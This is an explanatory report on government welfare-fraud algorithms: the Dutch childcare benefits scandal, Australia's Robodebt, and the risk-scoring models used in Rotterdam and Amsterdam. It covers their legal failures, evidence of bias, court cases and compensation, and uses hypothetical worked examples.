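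In two cases in 2014, the office searched by nationality alone. One search covered 363 Bulgarian applicants. The other covered all 6,047 Ghanaians who had applied since January 2013, after a fraud alert that concerned only 120 to 150 people, according to Amnesty International. The quick scan of the Ghanaian applicants found no link between nationality and abuse, and indicated that a link with a particular location was more likely.

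A childminder's false timesheets are evidence against the childminder, but the parents may have known nothing about them. In several CAF cases, the office stopped benefit for an agency's clients as a group before finding out whether the parents were involved. In the best-known case, which concerned a childminding agency in Eindhoven, the National Ombudsman concluded in 2017 that the office had treated 232 families with disproportionate harshness. According to the tax news site Nextens, the same agency had discovered in 2016 that the tax authority was keeping a spreadsheet of parents' second nationalities. A nursery in Almere complained that the office had stopped benefit for half its parents, almost all of them of foreign origin.

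The tax authority also kept a blacklist, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), from 2013 until February 2020. Staff used it to record suspected tax and benefit fraud, and it came to include about 270,000 people. An entry could be based only on a tip or another agency's request for information. Most people did not know they were on the list, so they could not ask for corrections. Officials could treat a listing as a reason to run extra checks or to refuse a payment plan or debt relief. In 2022 the data protection authority fined the finance minister €3.7 million over the list.

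### How one suspicion fed another

A screening team at the benefits office assessed tips about abuse and was involved in opening CAF inquiries. According to *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, staff added the model's risk scores to these assessments, and the team could pass them on to CAF investigators and fraud teams. The tax authority had said that it used the scores only to add information to tips it already had, and never to choose CAF cases. But if the scores reached people who helped decide whether to open an inquiry, they could still have influenced which cases were chosen.

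A high score could look like separate evidence of fraud when it appeared in a CAF file beside a tip about a dishonest childminder. Nationality could also count twice, first by helping to raise the score and then as part of the quick scan.

The office also used the scores to help select addresses for joint inspections with other agencies, and to help decide whether to investigate people whom a financial crime partnership had named in connection with terrorist financing. After the model's last run in late 2019, staff kept using the old scores for both purposes until July 2020. By then a parent might have changed her hours, corrected her application or stopped claiming.

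In December 2021 the government told parliament that CAF inquiries into benefits had not used the model. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën corrected that statement four months later, after questions from journalists, and described the wider use of the scores as worrying. The ministry then hired the accountancy firm PwC to trace where else the scores had gone, as the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2023) reported.

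### One missed payment

Nadia, a hypothetical single mother, earns €15,000 a year. Her nursery costs €12,000 a year. The benefit pays 96% of that, or €11,520, and she has to pay the remaining €480 in monthly instalments of €40.

A parent adds a day of nursery, and the model scores the change, which puts her application near the top of the list. The office withholds her next payment of €960 and asks for her contract, her invoices and proof that she has paid her share. Her bank statements show that she made eleven payments of €40 but missed the twelfth.

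Until the end of 2019, the office applied the law strictly at this stage. According to the Staatssecretaris van Financiën, a reviewer could stop and reclaim the benefit if some information was missing or if the parent had not paid a small part of her own contribution. Amnesty International found that a missing signature on the childcare contract could be enough. The office therefore demands the full €11,520 from Nadia, who did not pay €40 of her costs. If it had disallowed only that €40, she would have owed 96% of it, or €38.40.

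The office had reason to check that parents paid their share, because some childminding agencies had offered "free" childcare by dropping the parents' contribution and charging the state for the rest. But it applied the same rule to a parent who had missed one instalment as to one who had never paid anything. The rule also fell hardest on the poorest families, because they received the most benefit. A high earner with the same nursery bill would have received about €4,000 and could have lost no more than that.

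Parents who asked which document was missing, or what they had done wrong, often got no answer. In practice they had to prove their whole claim was correct without knowing which part the office doubted. The office reclaimed tens of thousands of euros from some parents.

### The "intent or gross negligence" label

Parents with a large debt could normally ask to repay it in instalments. The office refused these requests if it had marked the parents with "intent or gross negligence" (*opzet/grove schuld*), a label that was supposed to describe a person's behaviour.

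In practice, the office often assigned the label based on the amount of money involved. According to Amnesty International, which drew on the 2020 parliamentary investigation, parents whom the office regarded as fraudsters received the label by default if they had more than €10,000 a year in benefit or had to repay more than €3,000. Nobody checked whether they had acted intentionally. The office used the €3,000 threshold to process thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly.

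Nadia would be over both thresholds once a reviewer treated her as a fraudster. Her debt is above €3,000 only because the office, under its own rule, reclaimed the whole year's benefit over one missed instalment. The office then treats the size of the debt as proof of bad intent, as Michigan did with unanswered questionnaires, and she has to pay more than three-quarters of her annual income at once.

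The tax authority had promised that its new fraud detection methods would recover enough money to cover their costs. Amnesty International argues that this promise encouraged officials to reclaim as much as possible, whether or not the accusations were true. Families fell behind on rent and mortgages, and some lost their homes. Others went through illness or divorce. In 2016 and 2017, four public bodies, including the Court of Audit and the National Ombudsman, warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt.

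### Why the courts did not stop it

A parent could object to the office's decision and then go to court. The highest court for these disputes, the judicial division of the Council of State, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years. It held that parents who could not show they had paid the full cost of childcare had no right to any benefit for it. Under the benefits law, a parent owes an overpayment "in its entirety", and the court took this to mean that the office had to reclaim all of it, whatever the effect on the family.

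This left lower courts with little discretion. A judge might have found Nadia's debt absurd, but the legal question was whether she had paid her €480, and she had paid €440. Judges also handled parents' cases one at a time. They could see a missed payment in a single file, but not that the office had stopped benefit for everyone at the same agency, or that a nationality indicator had helped to select the case.

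On 23 October 2019 the Council of State changed its reading of the law on both points, although parliament had not amended it. It ruled that parents who had paid part of the cost could keep the benefit for that part. It also ruled that the law set out what a parent owed but did not oblige the office to collect the full sum, so officials had to consider whether doing so would be disproportionate. In 2021 the court reviewed its own case law, concluded that it had kept to its strict reading for too long, and apologised.

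### Inquiries and the government's resignation

The data protection authority began investigating after a tip in April 2017. That July the tax authority replied that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants, and that nationality played no part in selecting parents for extra checks. In May 2018 the benefits system still contained dual nationality records for 1.4 million people. The director of the benefits office acknowledged in April 2019 that the July 2017 reply had been wrong or incomplete.

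In a July 2020 report, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found three violations of data protection law: storing the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, using nationality in the risk model, and using it in the search for organised fraud. It also judged the last two discriminatory. Nationality had some relevance, because foreign residents must be in the country lawfully to receive the benefit, but the model did not check whether they were. Combining nationality with residence status would have indicated entitlement more accurately and singled out fewer people for being foreign. The trade publication Computable reported that the authority later fined the finance minister €2.75 million.

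The authority did not find enough evidence of discrimination by race. Amnesty International disagrees and calls the model racial profiling, arguing that nationality is closely tied to ethnicity. Amnesty's case is stronger for the CAF inquiries than for the model, which treated all non-Dutch applicants alike. The search of Ghanaian applicants singled out one national group, and civil servants referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest".

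In December 2020 the parliamentary committee report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") concluded that parents had for years had no real chance to prove their innocence. It also found that the benefits office had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and that the legislature and the administrative courts shared the blame. Prime minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned a month later. The cabinet also acknowledged that parents with a foreign or second nationality had been more likely to be investigated.

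A broader parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy reported in 2024, and the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, published its conclusions. The inquiry concluded that members of parliament had neglected their duty as lawmakers and driven the harsh policy on fraud, and that their efforts to hold the government to account had been slow to make a difference.

### How much the model explains

The risk model was only one of the ways parents came under suspicion, and it is hard to say how many of the victims it selected. Accounts of the affair still often present it as a scandal about an algorithm.

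The 26,000 childcare reviews that followed the model's selections are not a count of victims, because some parents went through more than one review and the figure includes people whose claims the reviewers approved. A common estimate that the tax authority wrongly treated 26,000 parents as fraudsters uses the same number but measures something different. The review figure also excludes parents who came under suspicion only because of a tip about their childminder. A parent in a CAF case might also have a risk score in her file, so the two groups overlap. In 2022 the State Secretary for Finance promised to compare the people the model had selected with those on FSV and those who had applied for compensation. A later official investigation began by noting that, after several earlier ones, there was still too little information about how selection had affected people.

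Amnesty International, whose report did much to make the model known abroad, calls the model a small but important part of the affair and does not argue that it caused all the harm.

Without the model, the Eindhoven families would still have lost their benefit, because the case against them began with suspicion of their agency. The other people the model selected might have escaped attention, or a tip might have led the office to them anyway. If the office had kept the model but reclaimed only the costs that parents had not paid, Nadia would have owed €38.40. She would not have been ruined, though the selection would still have been discriminatory and her payment late.

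The all-or-nothing rule and the refusal of payment plans explain most of the financial damage. The model, the tips and the group investigations determined who was exposed to it. The official study cautiously makes a similar point, that closer supervision could lead to disproportionate harm because a small mistake had such large consequences. Treating the model as a minor technical matter is therefore misleading, because the office knew, or could have known, how harshly it punished small errors, and it used a program that sent mostly poor single parents to the staff who looked for those errors.

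### Compensation

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent whom the tax authority had wrongly accused of fraud, and more to those with larger losses. It initially expected a few thousand victims. More than 68,000 people have come forward, and 44,000 have received compensation, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026).

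The article summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, published in June 2026, which found that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 had not been victims. NRC relied on seven people closely involved in the compensation scheme and on internal emails and memos. The disputed payments went to parents who qualified because the office had supposedly stopped their benefit without first sending them a letter. Without that letter, a parent would have had no chance to show that she was not committing fraud, and the government treated that lack of a chance to respond as proof that the office had been biased against her.

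The tax authority did have records of these letters, which showed that many of the parents had received one. Officials warned about this from the start. According to NRC's sources, the responsible ministers knew about the records but blocked their use, partly because they feared people would accuse the government of mistreating parents again. The ministry has not explicitly denied the findings. It says it was widely assumed early on that the records were incomplete, so it chose to believe parents who said they had received no letter. Earlier in 2026, government auditors concluded that there was no doubt about the records' accuracy.

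The estimate of 20,000 is well supported, but it is not based on a review of each file, which the ministry says is the only way to establish the true number. Some parents in this group may also have had other grounds for compensation, because a letter shows only that a parent had a chance to respond, not whether the office dealt fairly with her response. Even if all 20,000 payments were mistaken, this finding does not cast doubt on the compensation paid to about 24,000 other parents.

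The work is not finished. The State Secretary for Finance expected officials to finish fully assessing parents' cases by the end of 2025, except for those of hard-to-reach parents, which would continue into 2026. Parents seeking compensation for further losses can use one of two simplified routes, which end in a standard offer and a settlement, or insist on a formal decision. The government has said it will not change these arrangements again, because earlier changes led some parents to hold out for a better offer. After NRC's report, it told parliament that it shared members' unease and was exploring whether the letter records could help prevent further payments from accumulating under the follow-on schemes.

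## Australia: estimated income turned into welfare debts, 2015–2019

Robodebt is the popular name for a programme in which the Australian government estimated welfare claimants' fortnightly earnings and billed them for any benefit the estimate suggested they should not have received. The software matched tax records with welfare records and divided income into fortnightly amounts. It did not predict who was likely to claim falsely, as a risk score would. The Department of Human Services recorded the estimated overpayments as debts, and claimants had to prove the estimates wrong.

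The programme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. According to Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement) [2026] FCA 1029*, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each on average. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Much of what is known about how this happened comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes.

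### What officers used to check

The department had compared tax and welfare records for years before Robodebt. Officers investigated about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. According to the Royal Commission's description, quoted by the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), an officer read the file and asked the claimant whether there was an easy explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. The department could raise a debt only after this check.

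Officers rarely averaged a person's income over a period, and when they did, the claimant had usually agreed to it. Averaging was legitimate if other evidence showed that the person had been paid a steady wage, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023).

In 2015 the department set out to process 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken officers 43 years at the old rate. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the inquiry's list of changes. The department began to treat the tax office's figures as its main source on earnings, even if neither the employer nor the claimant had confirmed them. It stopped using its legal powers to get pay records from employers and left claimants to find the records themselves. It also planned to handle most cases online, with as little staff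 involvement as possible.

Ministers expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure. They assumed that hundreds of thousands of old discrepancies contained a lot of unrecovered money. But officers had already reviewed the roughly 20,000 most suspicious files from each of the years covered, and had probably found most of the overpayments.

### A year's pay divided by 26

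Liam, a hypothetical claimant, is out of work for the first half of a tax year. He receives welfare payments for 13 fortnights and correctly declares no income. He then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns A$26,000 over the other 13 fortnights.

| Income per fortnight | On benefit (13 fortnights) | In work (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| What Liam earned | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| What averaging assigns to him | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

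Under the Social Security Act, a person's benefit generally depends on income in the particular fortnight and starts to fall only when that income passes a set amount. In a simplified example, Liam can earn A$100 a fortnight before losing 50 cents of benefit for every further dollar. An assumed income of A$1,000 a fortnight would therefore reduce his benefit by A$450. Over 13 fortnights on benefit, he appears to owe A$5,850, although he was entitled to every payment. Michigan created debts in the same way by spreading quarterly wages over weeks.

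The department often averaged income over the employment dates the employer had given the tax office, instead of dividing by 26. If Liam's employer had entered the right dates, averaging would have assigned him no income while he was on benefit. But the dates were sometimes wrong, and even correct dates don't help a casual worker whose shifts change from week to week. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, writing for Austaxpolicy, points out that students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

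In 2014, before the scheme started, the department analysed debts calculated by averaging and found that just over 95% differed from the amounts calculated manually. This was a clear warning against billing people based on averages alone, although the figure doesn't show how large the differences were or in which direction.

### From the letter to the debt

The department wrote to people about the discrepancy and told them to explain it online. Some of the jobs had ended five years earlier, and claimants had no reason to keep their payslips that long.

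A pilot in May and June 2015 covered 2,600 people, and about 60% of them did not respond. The department had budgeted for a much lower rate. It planned to average the income of anyone who didn't reply, so the Royal Commission concluded that about 60% of cases could be expected to end in a probably inaccurate debt. Officials drafted a brief on the pilot for the head of the department, but a manager stopped it.

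The department reported that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the remaining 20% an error rate. Neither figure measures accuracy, because the 80% could include people who had not replied. After the department revised the process in February 2017, it raised no debt against about 48% of people who received a letter. It still used averaging to calculate between 52% and 66% of debts in the following three financial years.

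The department also routinely added a 10% "recovery fee", which would bring Liam's bill to A$6,435. This penalty required good evidence that the person had failed to report a change in income. Officials seem to have assumed that anyone with an averaged debt had failed to report something, so they used the estimate to prove both the debt and the claimant's fault.

### How the department collected

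People still on benefit had 28 days to agree a repayment plan before the department started deducting money from their payments. The department could order the tax office to hand over the refunds of people who had left benefit, or order a bank to hand over their savings. Software generated the vast majority of these orders.

The New Daily (2023) reported that the department passed nearly 300,000 debts, worth A$955 million, to private collectors, who recovered A$97 million. The department paid three firms A$11.6 million in commission. Because the firms earned more when they recovered more, the Royal Commission saw a conflict between this incentive and their duties to the people they were pursuing, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt*.

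At the end of 2016, Parliament removed a six-year time limit on recovering welfare debts and allowed the department to stop some debtors from leaving the country. In June 2018 Michael Keenan, then the responsible minister, approved a proposal to use travel bans against people with Robodebt debts, adding, "We can go harder with this measure." The department also began to charge interest on more of the debts.

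Two mothers told the Royal Commission that their sons had died by suicide after being caught up in the programme. The Commission described a third death that appeared to have resulted from a discrepancy letter. It was confident that there had been others.

### Legal advice that Cabinet did not see

The Department of Human Services ran welfare payments, while the Department of Social Services was in charge of welfare policy and law. The compliance branch of Human Services, which was under pressure to review more cases, came up with the idea for Robodebt. In June 2014 the branch wrote that the law already allowed income averaging, but the provision it cited permits averaging only in specific circumstances.

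Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised in late 2014 that a debt calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the law, and a policy adviser warned that the amount could be wrong. In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, received a briefing saying that the plan would need new legislation.

Within two weeks of Morrison approving development of the plan, officials had drafted a proposal stating that it required no legislation. A bill would have forced the government to explain averaging to parliament. The version that went to Cabinet's budget committee did not mention averaging, and it said that the method for assessing income and calculating overpayments would stay the same. The committee approved it on 25 March 2015. The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he knew the plan still involved averaging and did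 not ask why it no longer needed a change in the law.

Social Services later asked a law firm, Clayton Utz, whether averaging was lawful. The firm sent draft advice in August 2018. Officials paid the invoice but never had the advice finalised, and the department kept raising debts for more than a year.

### Frontline staff and the Ombudsman

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw that the process did not give staff the information they needed to investigate a discrepancy properly. She raised this with her supervisor, a help desk and her directors in early 2016, and emailed the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, in January 2017. That month another employee told a journalist that officers could not check the system's results against evidence claimants or employers had already supplied.

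The department publicly dismissed the second employee's claims as incorrect, but it also introduced a manual step before staff used averaging to calculate a debt. The Royal Commission took this change as tacit confirmation of some of the complaints. The manual step did not fix the main problem, because officers could still substitute an average for missing evidence. Staff had handled the programme's first year largely by hand, before the online system launched in July 2016, and were already using averaging far more than they had previously.

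The Royal Commission nevertheless called removing people from the process "a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*. Automation let the department pursue hundreds of thousands of people at once. It also removed the conversation in which Liam could have told an officer when he started work. But adding staff would not have made debts based on averaged income lawful.

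The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry into the programme in January 2017 and examined whether it was legal. Social Services at first withheld its 2014 advice. It later sent the advice with a new opinion that averaging was acceptable as a last resort, and falsely said that Human Services had changed its plans in response to the earlier concerns. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the programme was operating consistently with the law, and both departments cited the report to defend the programme.

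The Ombudsman returned to the question in a draft follow-up report in February 2019. Human Services replied that its legal position was "not uncertain" and asked for the section on legality to be removed, and the Ombudsman removed it. On 27 March, two days before the final version arrived, the government's own solicitors advised the department that a claimant who was challenging averaging in court had good prospects of winning.

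### Tribunal rulings that applied to one claimant at a time

Claimants could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed decisions by government agencies and could set them aside. From 2016 some of its members rejected debts based on averaging. In one case, on 8 March 2017, the tribunal ruled the practice unlawful because an average was not sufficient evidence of what someone had earned. Terry Carney, a law professor who served at the tribunal for almost 40 years, also ruled repeatedly against the debts. Carney held that claimants did not have to produce payslips to avoid a debt, according to The New Daily (2023).

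A ruling cancelled the debt of the person who had appealed, but Human Services kept applying the same formula to everyone else. Carney said the department normally appealed quickly when a ruling threatened a major policy. It did not appeal any of the rulings that its averaged debts were unlawful.

An appeal would have taken the case to the tribunal's second tier and made it public. First-tier welfare rulings generally remained private, so the department avoided bad publicity by accepting its losses, as The Canberra Times reported from the Royal Commission's findings. Accepting a loss meant giving up one debt rather than risking the whole programme on appeal. The privacy also made it harder for claimants to learn that other people had won with the same argument.

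Senior staff knew about the rulings. The manager of the department's appeals branch accepted at the inquiry that not appealing the March 2017 ruling amounted to admitting it was correct. The department's chief lawyer received summaries of the tribunal cases in April and May 2017. In early 2018 she told the department's new head that the department had made no error in a case Carney had decided, because it had relied on the information it had at the time.

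A federal judge later said that the government could have spared people much of the hardship by following the tribunal's rulings, or by appealing them and letting a court settle the question. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes this passage as a lesson for other agencies.

### The court cases that ended it

Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court on 4 February 2019, and the department recalculated it five days later. The Royal Commission concluded that the government was trying to avoid a judgment on whether averaging was lawful, and that it did the same after Deanna Amato filed a similar case in June.

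The government's solicitors had recommended seeking a senior legal opinion, possibly from the Solicitor-General, who advises the government on major legal questions. The department took five months to prepare the request. The opinion arrived on 24 September 2019 and said that parts of the averaging process did not comply with the law. The minister, Stuart Robert, did not learn of it until 29 October. Another lawyer advised in October that the government had no properly arguable defence against Amato.

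On 19 November Robert announced that the department would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income. The government then agreed to court orders in Amato's case and accepted that averaged tax data alone could not establish her debt, according to BTW Media.

A class action led by Katherine Prygodicz began on the day of the announcement. In 2020, during the case, the government decided to cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. The Royal Commission's totals, slightly lower than Beach's, are A$1.751 billion written off and A$746 million refunded. The parties settled in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. The government agreed to pay A$112 million, mostly as interest on the money it had taken, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. When the court approved the settlement in June 2021, it also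 declared that debt decisions based solely on averaged tax data were invalid, subject to certain conditions, according to a summary by Level 27 Chambers.

### The second settlement

The Royal Commission made public thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen in 2021. The documents supported a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew, or did not care, that their actions were unlawful and likely to cause harm. Two class members sought to reopen the settlement in September 2024. The government agreed to a new settlement a year later, and Justice Jonathan Beach approved it in June 2026.

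It is worth up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for compensation, from which A$35 million goes to the company that funded the litigation. What people can claim depends on what the department did to them:

| Situation | Payment |
|---|---|
| The department took money for a debt that averaging had created or inflated | A$1,750, with no further proof |
| The department took nothing, or no more than the person really owed | A$1,000, with proof of loss or harm |
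| The debt rested on income details that the person supplied after a letter | Nothing |

People in the first two rows can instead ask for an individual assessment and receive up to A$50,000 for psychiatric injury. Close relatives can claim if a Robodebt contributed to someone's death and the relatives became mentally ill as a result. The second row includes people whose debts were unlawful but who did owe money once officials had calculated the amount properly. The department could not tell from average income who owed money and who did not.

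About 116,000 people have registered, far fewer than the 433,000 with unlawful debts. One objector told the court that vulnerable people might not realise they had to register, since the first settlement hadn't required it. The administrators expect to make the fixed payments by February 2027 and finish the individual payments by July 2028. The New Daily (2026) puts Robodebt's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

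### Findings on officials

The Royal Commission referred six people in a sealed chapter to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

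The commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because key admissions made during its investigation can't be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four: Morrison, Campbell, the department's chief lawyer Annette Musolino, and Catherine Halbert, a senior Social Services official. The Royal Commission had criticised all four severely, but failing to ask questions or give proper advice is not necessarily corruption under Australian law.

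### Automated decisions in Australian law by late 2026

The Royal Commission recommended a single legal framework for automated decisions in government services. People would have a clear way to seek review, agencies would explain in plain language how they used automation, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. A public body would monitor and audit the systems. The commission also recommended that the tribunal publish important first-tier welfare rulings and that the department alert senior staff to such rulings. The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, some only in principle.

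According to the anti-corruption commission, the government has carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for officials who prepare legislation, states that a computer system needs express authority in legislation to make an administrative decision. This requirement puts the use of automation before parliament, but parliament could still authorise a formula that produces wrong debts.

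From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to include key details of their automated decision-making in their privacy policies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025). Someone like Liam could then learn that a computer was involved, but the duty would not require anyone to call his employer.

The general framework does not exist yet. The government consulted the public between November 2024 and January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025), and in 2026 it put the Attorney-General in charge of the work (iTnews, *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). On 7 September 2026, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill to enact the Royal Commission's two recommendations on automation, including requirements for human oversight and rights of review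 (The Medical Republic, *No more Robodebt*). The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is still consulting on its own version, according to an article republished by Kate Chaney (2026).

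## Rotterdam, Amsterdam and Dutch student grants: scores that choose whom to inspect

Unlike Australia's software, which created debts, the risk scores used in Rotterdam, Amsterdam and the Dutch student grants agency put people on a list for inspection. Officials then decided whether those people had broken the rules. Authorities that work this way often say that the score is only advice and a person makes the decision, which is partly true because inspectors at least looked for evidence before anyone lost money. But an inspection can itself be a hardship, and the choice of whom to inspect affects who gets caught.

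### The fraud scorecard

Dutch municipalities scored benefit recipients long before they had machine learning. For two decades, more than a hundred of them used the *fraudescorekaart* (fraud scorecard), a spreadsheet with a small program attached, according to *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*. Lighthouse Reports, the group of investigative journalists that published it, obtained the scorecard and reconstructed its calculations. The risk indicators included working as a taxi driver, level of education and living in a poor neighbourhood. The national employment agency had distributed the scorecard, but no outsider had ever validated it.

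In some municipalities, people with high scores got far more checks than people with low ones, including unannounced home visits. Tamara, a young woman in Horst aan de Maas, scored high when she filled in the scorecard for the journalists, partly because of her debts. While on benefit, she had frequent checks and home visits, which she said harmed her mental health. The journalists could not confirm what score the municipality had given her, but her treatment closely matched its protocol for high scores, under which officials check people more closely before finding anything wrong.

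The scorecard was withdrawn nationally in 2020 because officials worried about how it would look after the childcare benefit affair. A group of five municipalities near Utrecht kept using DPS-Matrix, software that made the same calculations. After the journalists contacted them, four municipalities said they would stop.

### Rotterdam's model, 2017–2021

Rotterdam used a model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to score all of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, relationships, mental health history and money problems. About 20 inputs concerned language, and others came from caseworkers' subjective notes, which could include comments on a person's physical appearance.

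The model consisted of 500 small decision trees. Each tree ran up to nine checks on a person's data, such as whether the person was a woman, and assigned a value at the end. Each new tree corrected errors left by the earlier ones, and the program combined the values into a score between 0 and 1. The city trained the model on people it had already investigated, each labelled "fraud" or "no fraud". The "fraud" label also covered unintentional breaches, so a high score did not mean that someone had probably cheated on purpose.

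Officials ranked recipients by score and referred the top tenth for investigation. On average they selected about 1,000 people a year, or roughly 3% of all recipients. Some only had to show bank statements or proof of address. Others had home visits in which investigators reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands or loss of the benefit.

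The city's aim of catching errors early was reasonable, because recipients must report changes in their finances and living situation, and the longer an error goes unnoticed, the more they have to repay. But the Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism, reported that government-backed auditors found residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them.

### What the journalists found inside the model

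Lighthouse Reports (2023) published an analysis of the model after about two years of requests. Rotterdam handed over the code and the finished model but refused to release the training data. It then accidentally disclosed some of that data, with names and other identifying details removed, in the source code of a file of charts.

The journalists first compared real groups in the data, such as parents and people without children. Parents appeared among the highest-scoring tenth 1.7 times as often as their share of the data would suggest. The journalists then made copies of the data in which they changed only one trait for everyone. When they gave everyone one child, the factor fell to 1.09. Most of the gap between parents and others therefore came from traits that tend to go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship.

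Language had a much larger effect. Lighthouse Reports found that, with everything else unchanged, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men. Combining traits widened the gaps. When the journalists changed everyone in the data to a migrant mother, the model flagged more than five times as many people as when they changed everyone to a single Dutch man.

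These gaps don't prove that the model was wrong about any group. If young mothers made more errors in their claims, an accurate model would give them higher scores. The journalists couldn't check whether they did because the city withheld the fraud labels. There is better evidence of a problem with age, which counted nearly three times as much as the next most important input. The model gave young people higher risk scores, but its training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative dataset of the same size would have had about 880.

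The model was also not very accurate. The city's own evaluation found it 50% better than choosing people at random, and in a random sample about 21% of recipients had broken some rule. If the 50% refers to the hit rate, the model's precision was about 32%, so roughly two in three people it flagged had done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist whom the journalists consulted, called its performance "essentially random guessing". That is too harsh if the city's figure is right, but the improvement over random selection was small for such an intrusive system.

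Rotterdam's code included a script to check whether the model over-selected people by gender, age, district or relationship status, but the city never ran it. The city found bias through other internal tests and changed the inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021. It later accepted that the language inputs were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background, and that no such model could be entirely free of bias.

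### Why selection matters even when the inspection is fair

In a hypothetical city, two groups of benefit recipients are the same size and make errors at the same rate. The city inspects 10% of group A and 2% of group B. Its inspectors find every error in the claims they check and never accuse anyone wrongly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Claims with an error | 2,000 | 2,000 |
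| Inspected | 1,000 | 200 |
| Inspected and found in error | 200 | 40 |
| Inspected with nothing wrong | 800 | 160 |

Every finding is correct, yet the city catches five times as many people in group A as in group B. A person with an error has a 10% chance of being caught in group A and a 2% chance in group B. The city also inspects five times as many people without errors in group A.

The records won't correct the imbalance. If the city divides next year's 1,200 inspections in proportion to the errors it found in each group this year, it will again inspect 1,000 people in group A and 200 in group B, and again find 200 errors in group A and 40 in group B.

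A risk model may also learn to score group A as riskier, depending on its training data. If the city counts everyone it didn't inspect as honest, the error rates will appear to be 2% for group A and 0.4% for the other group, and the model will rate group A as five times as risky. If the city trains the model only on people it inspected, as Rotterdam did, both groups will show an error rate of 20%, and the unequal number of inspections doesn't bias the model by itself.

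The damage returns if the city inspects the groups in different ways. Suppose inspectors visit homes in group A but only send letters to group B, and the letters catch half the errors. The recorded rates are then 20% and 10%, and the model learns a difference between the groups that does not exist.

Rotterdam's training data combined random samples with anonymous tips, people the model itself had selected, and "theme" investigations of particular groups, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half of the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in the random sample. Lighthouse Reports points out that if tips uncover more fraud than theme investigations, and tips are more often about women, the model will associate women with fraud. The journalists couldn't establish which groups this had affected. The city retrained the model every year, so each year's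 selections could influence the next. It could have checked the model against the random sample alone, because random sampling gives every group the same chance of inspection.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fairer model

Amsterdam wanted Smart Check, its model for new welfare applications, to avoid these problems. Caseworkers were already sending investigators the applications that looked wrong. The city hoped the model would send fewer people to investigators and that a larger share of investigations would end in a rejection. It also wanted to treat vulnerable groups fairly.

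Smart Check used only 15 inputs, on subjects such as housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. None recorded gender or nationality. The type of model was designed to let staff see how each input affected the score, and it flagged any application scoring above 0.56. Amsterdam was unusually open about the project. It gave Lighthouse Reports the code and ran the journalists' tests on confidential data, although it couldn't reproduce all of its earlier results exactly.

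According to *Researchworthiness*, Amsterdam's entry in the national Algorithm Register, when the model flagged an application, an enforcement officer first checked whether it really needed investigating. If it did, a second officer investigated and gave an opinion, and someone in another department decided whether to refuse it. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too much.

These steps helped protect applicants against a wrong refusal, and the first officer could reject the flag before an investigation began. But if that officer agreed with a mistaken flag, investigators could demand an applicant's bank statements, call her to meetings and visit her home. The city therefore also tried to make the selection of applicants for investigation fair.

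It had to decide what that meant. The figures below are for the model's first version. "Wrongly flagged" means the application did not need an investigation.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
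| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

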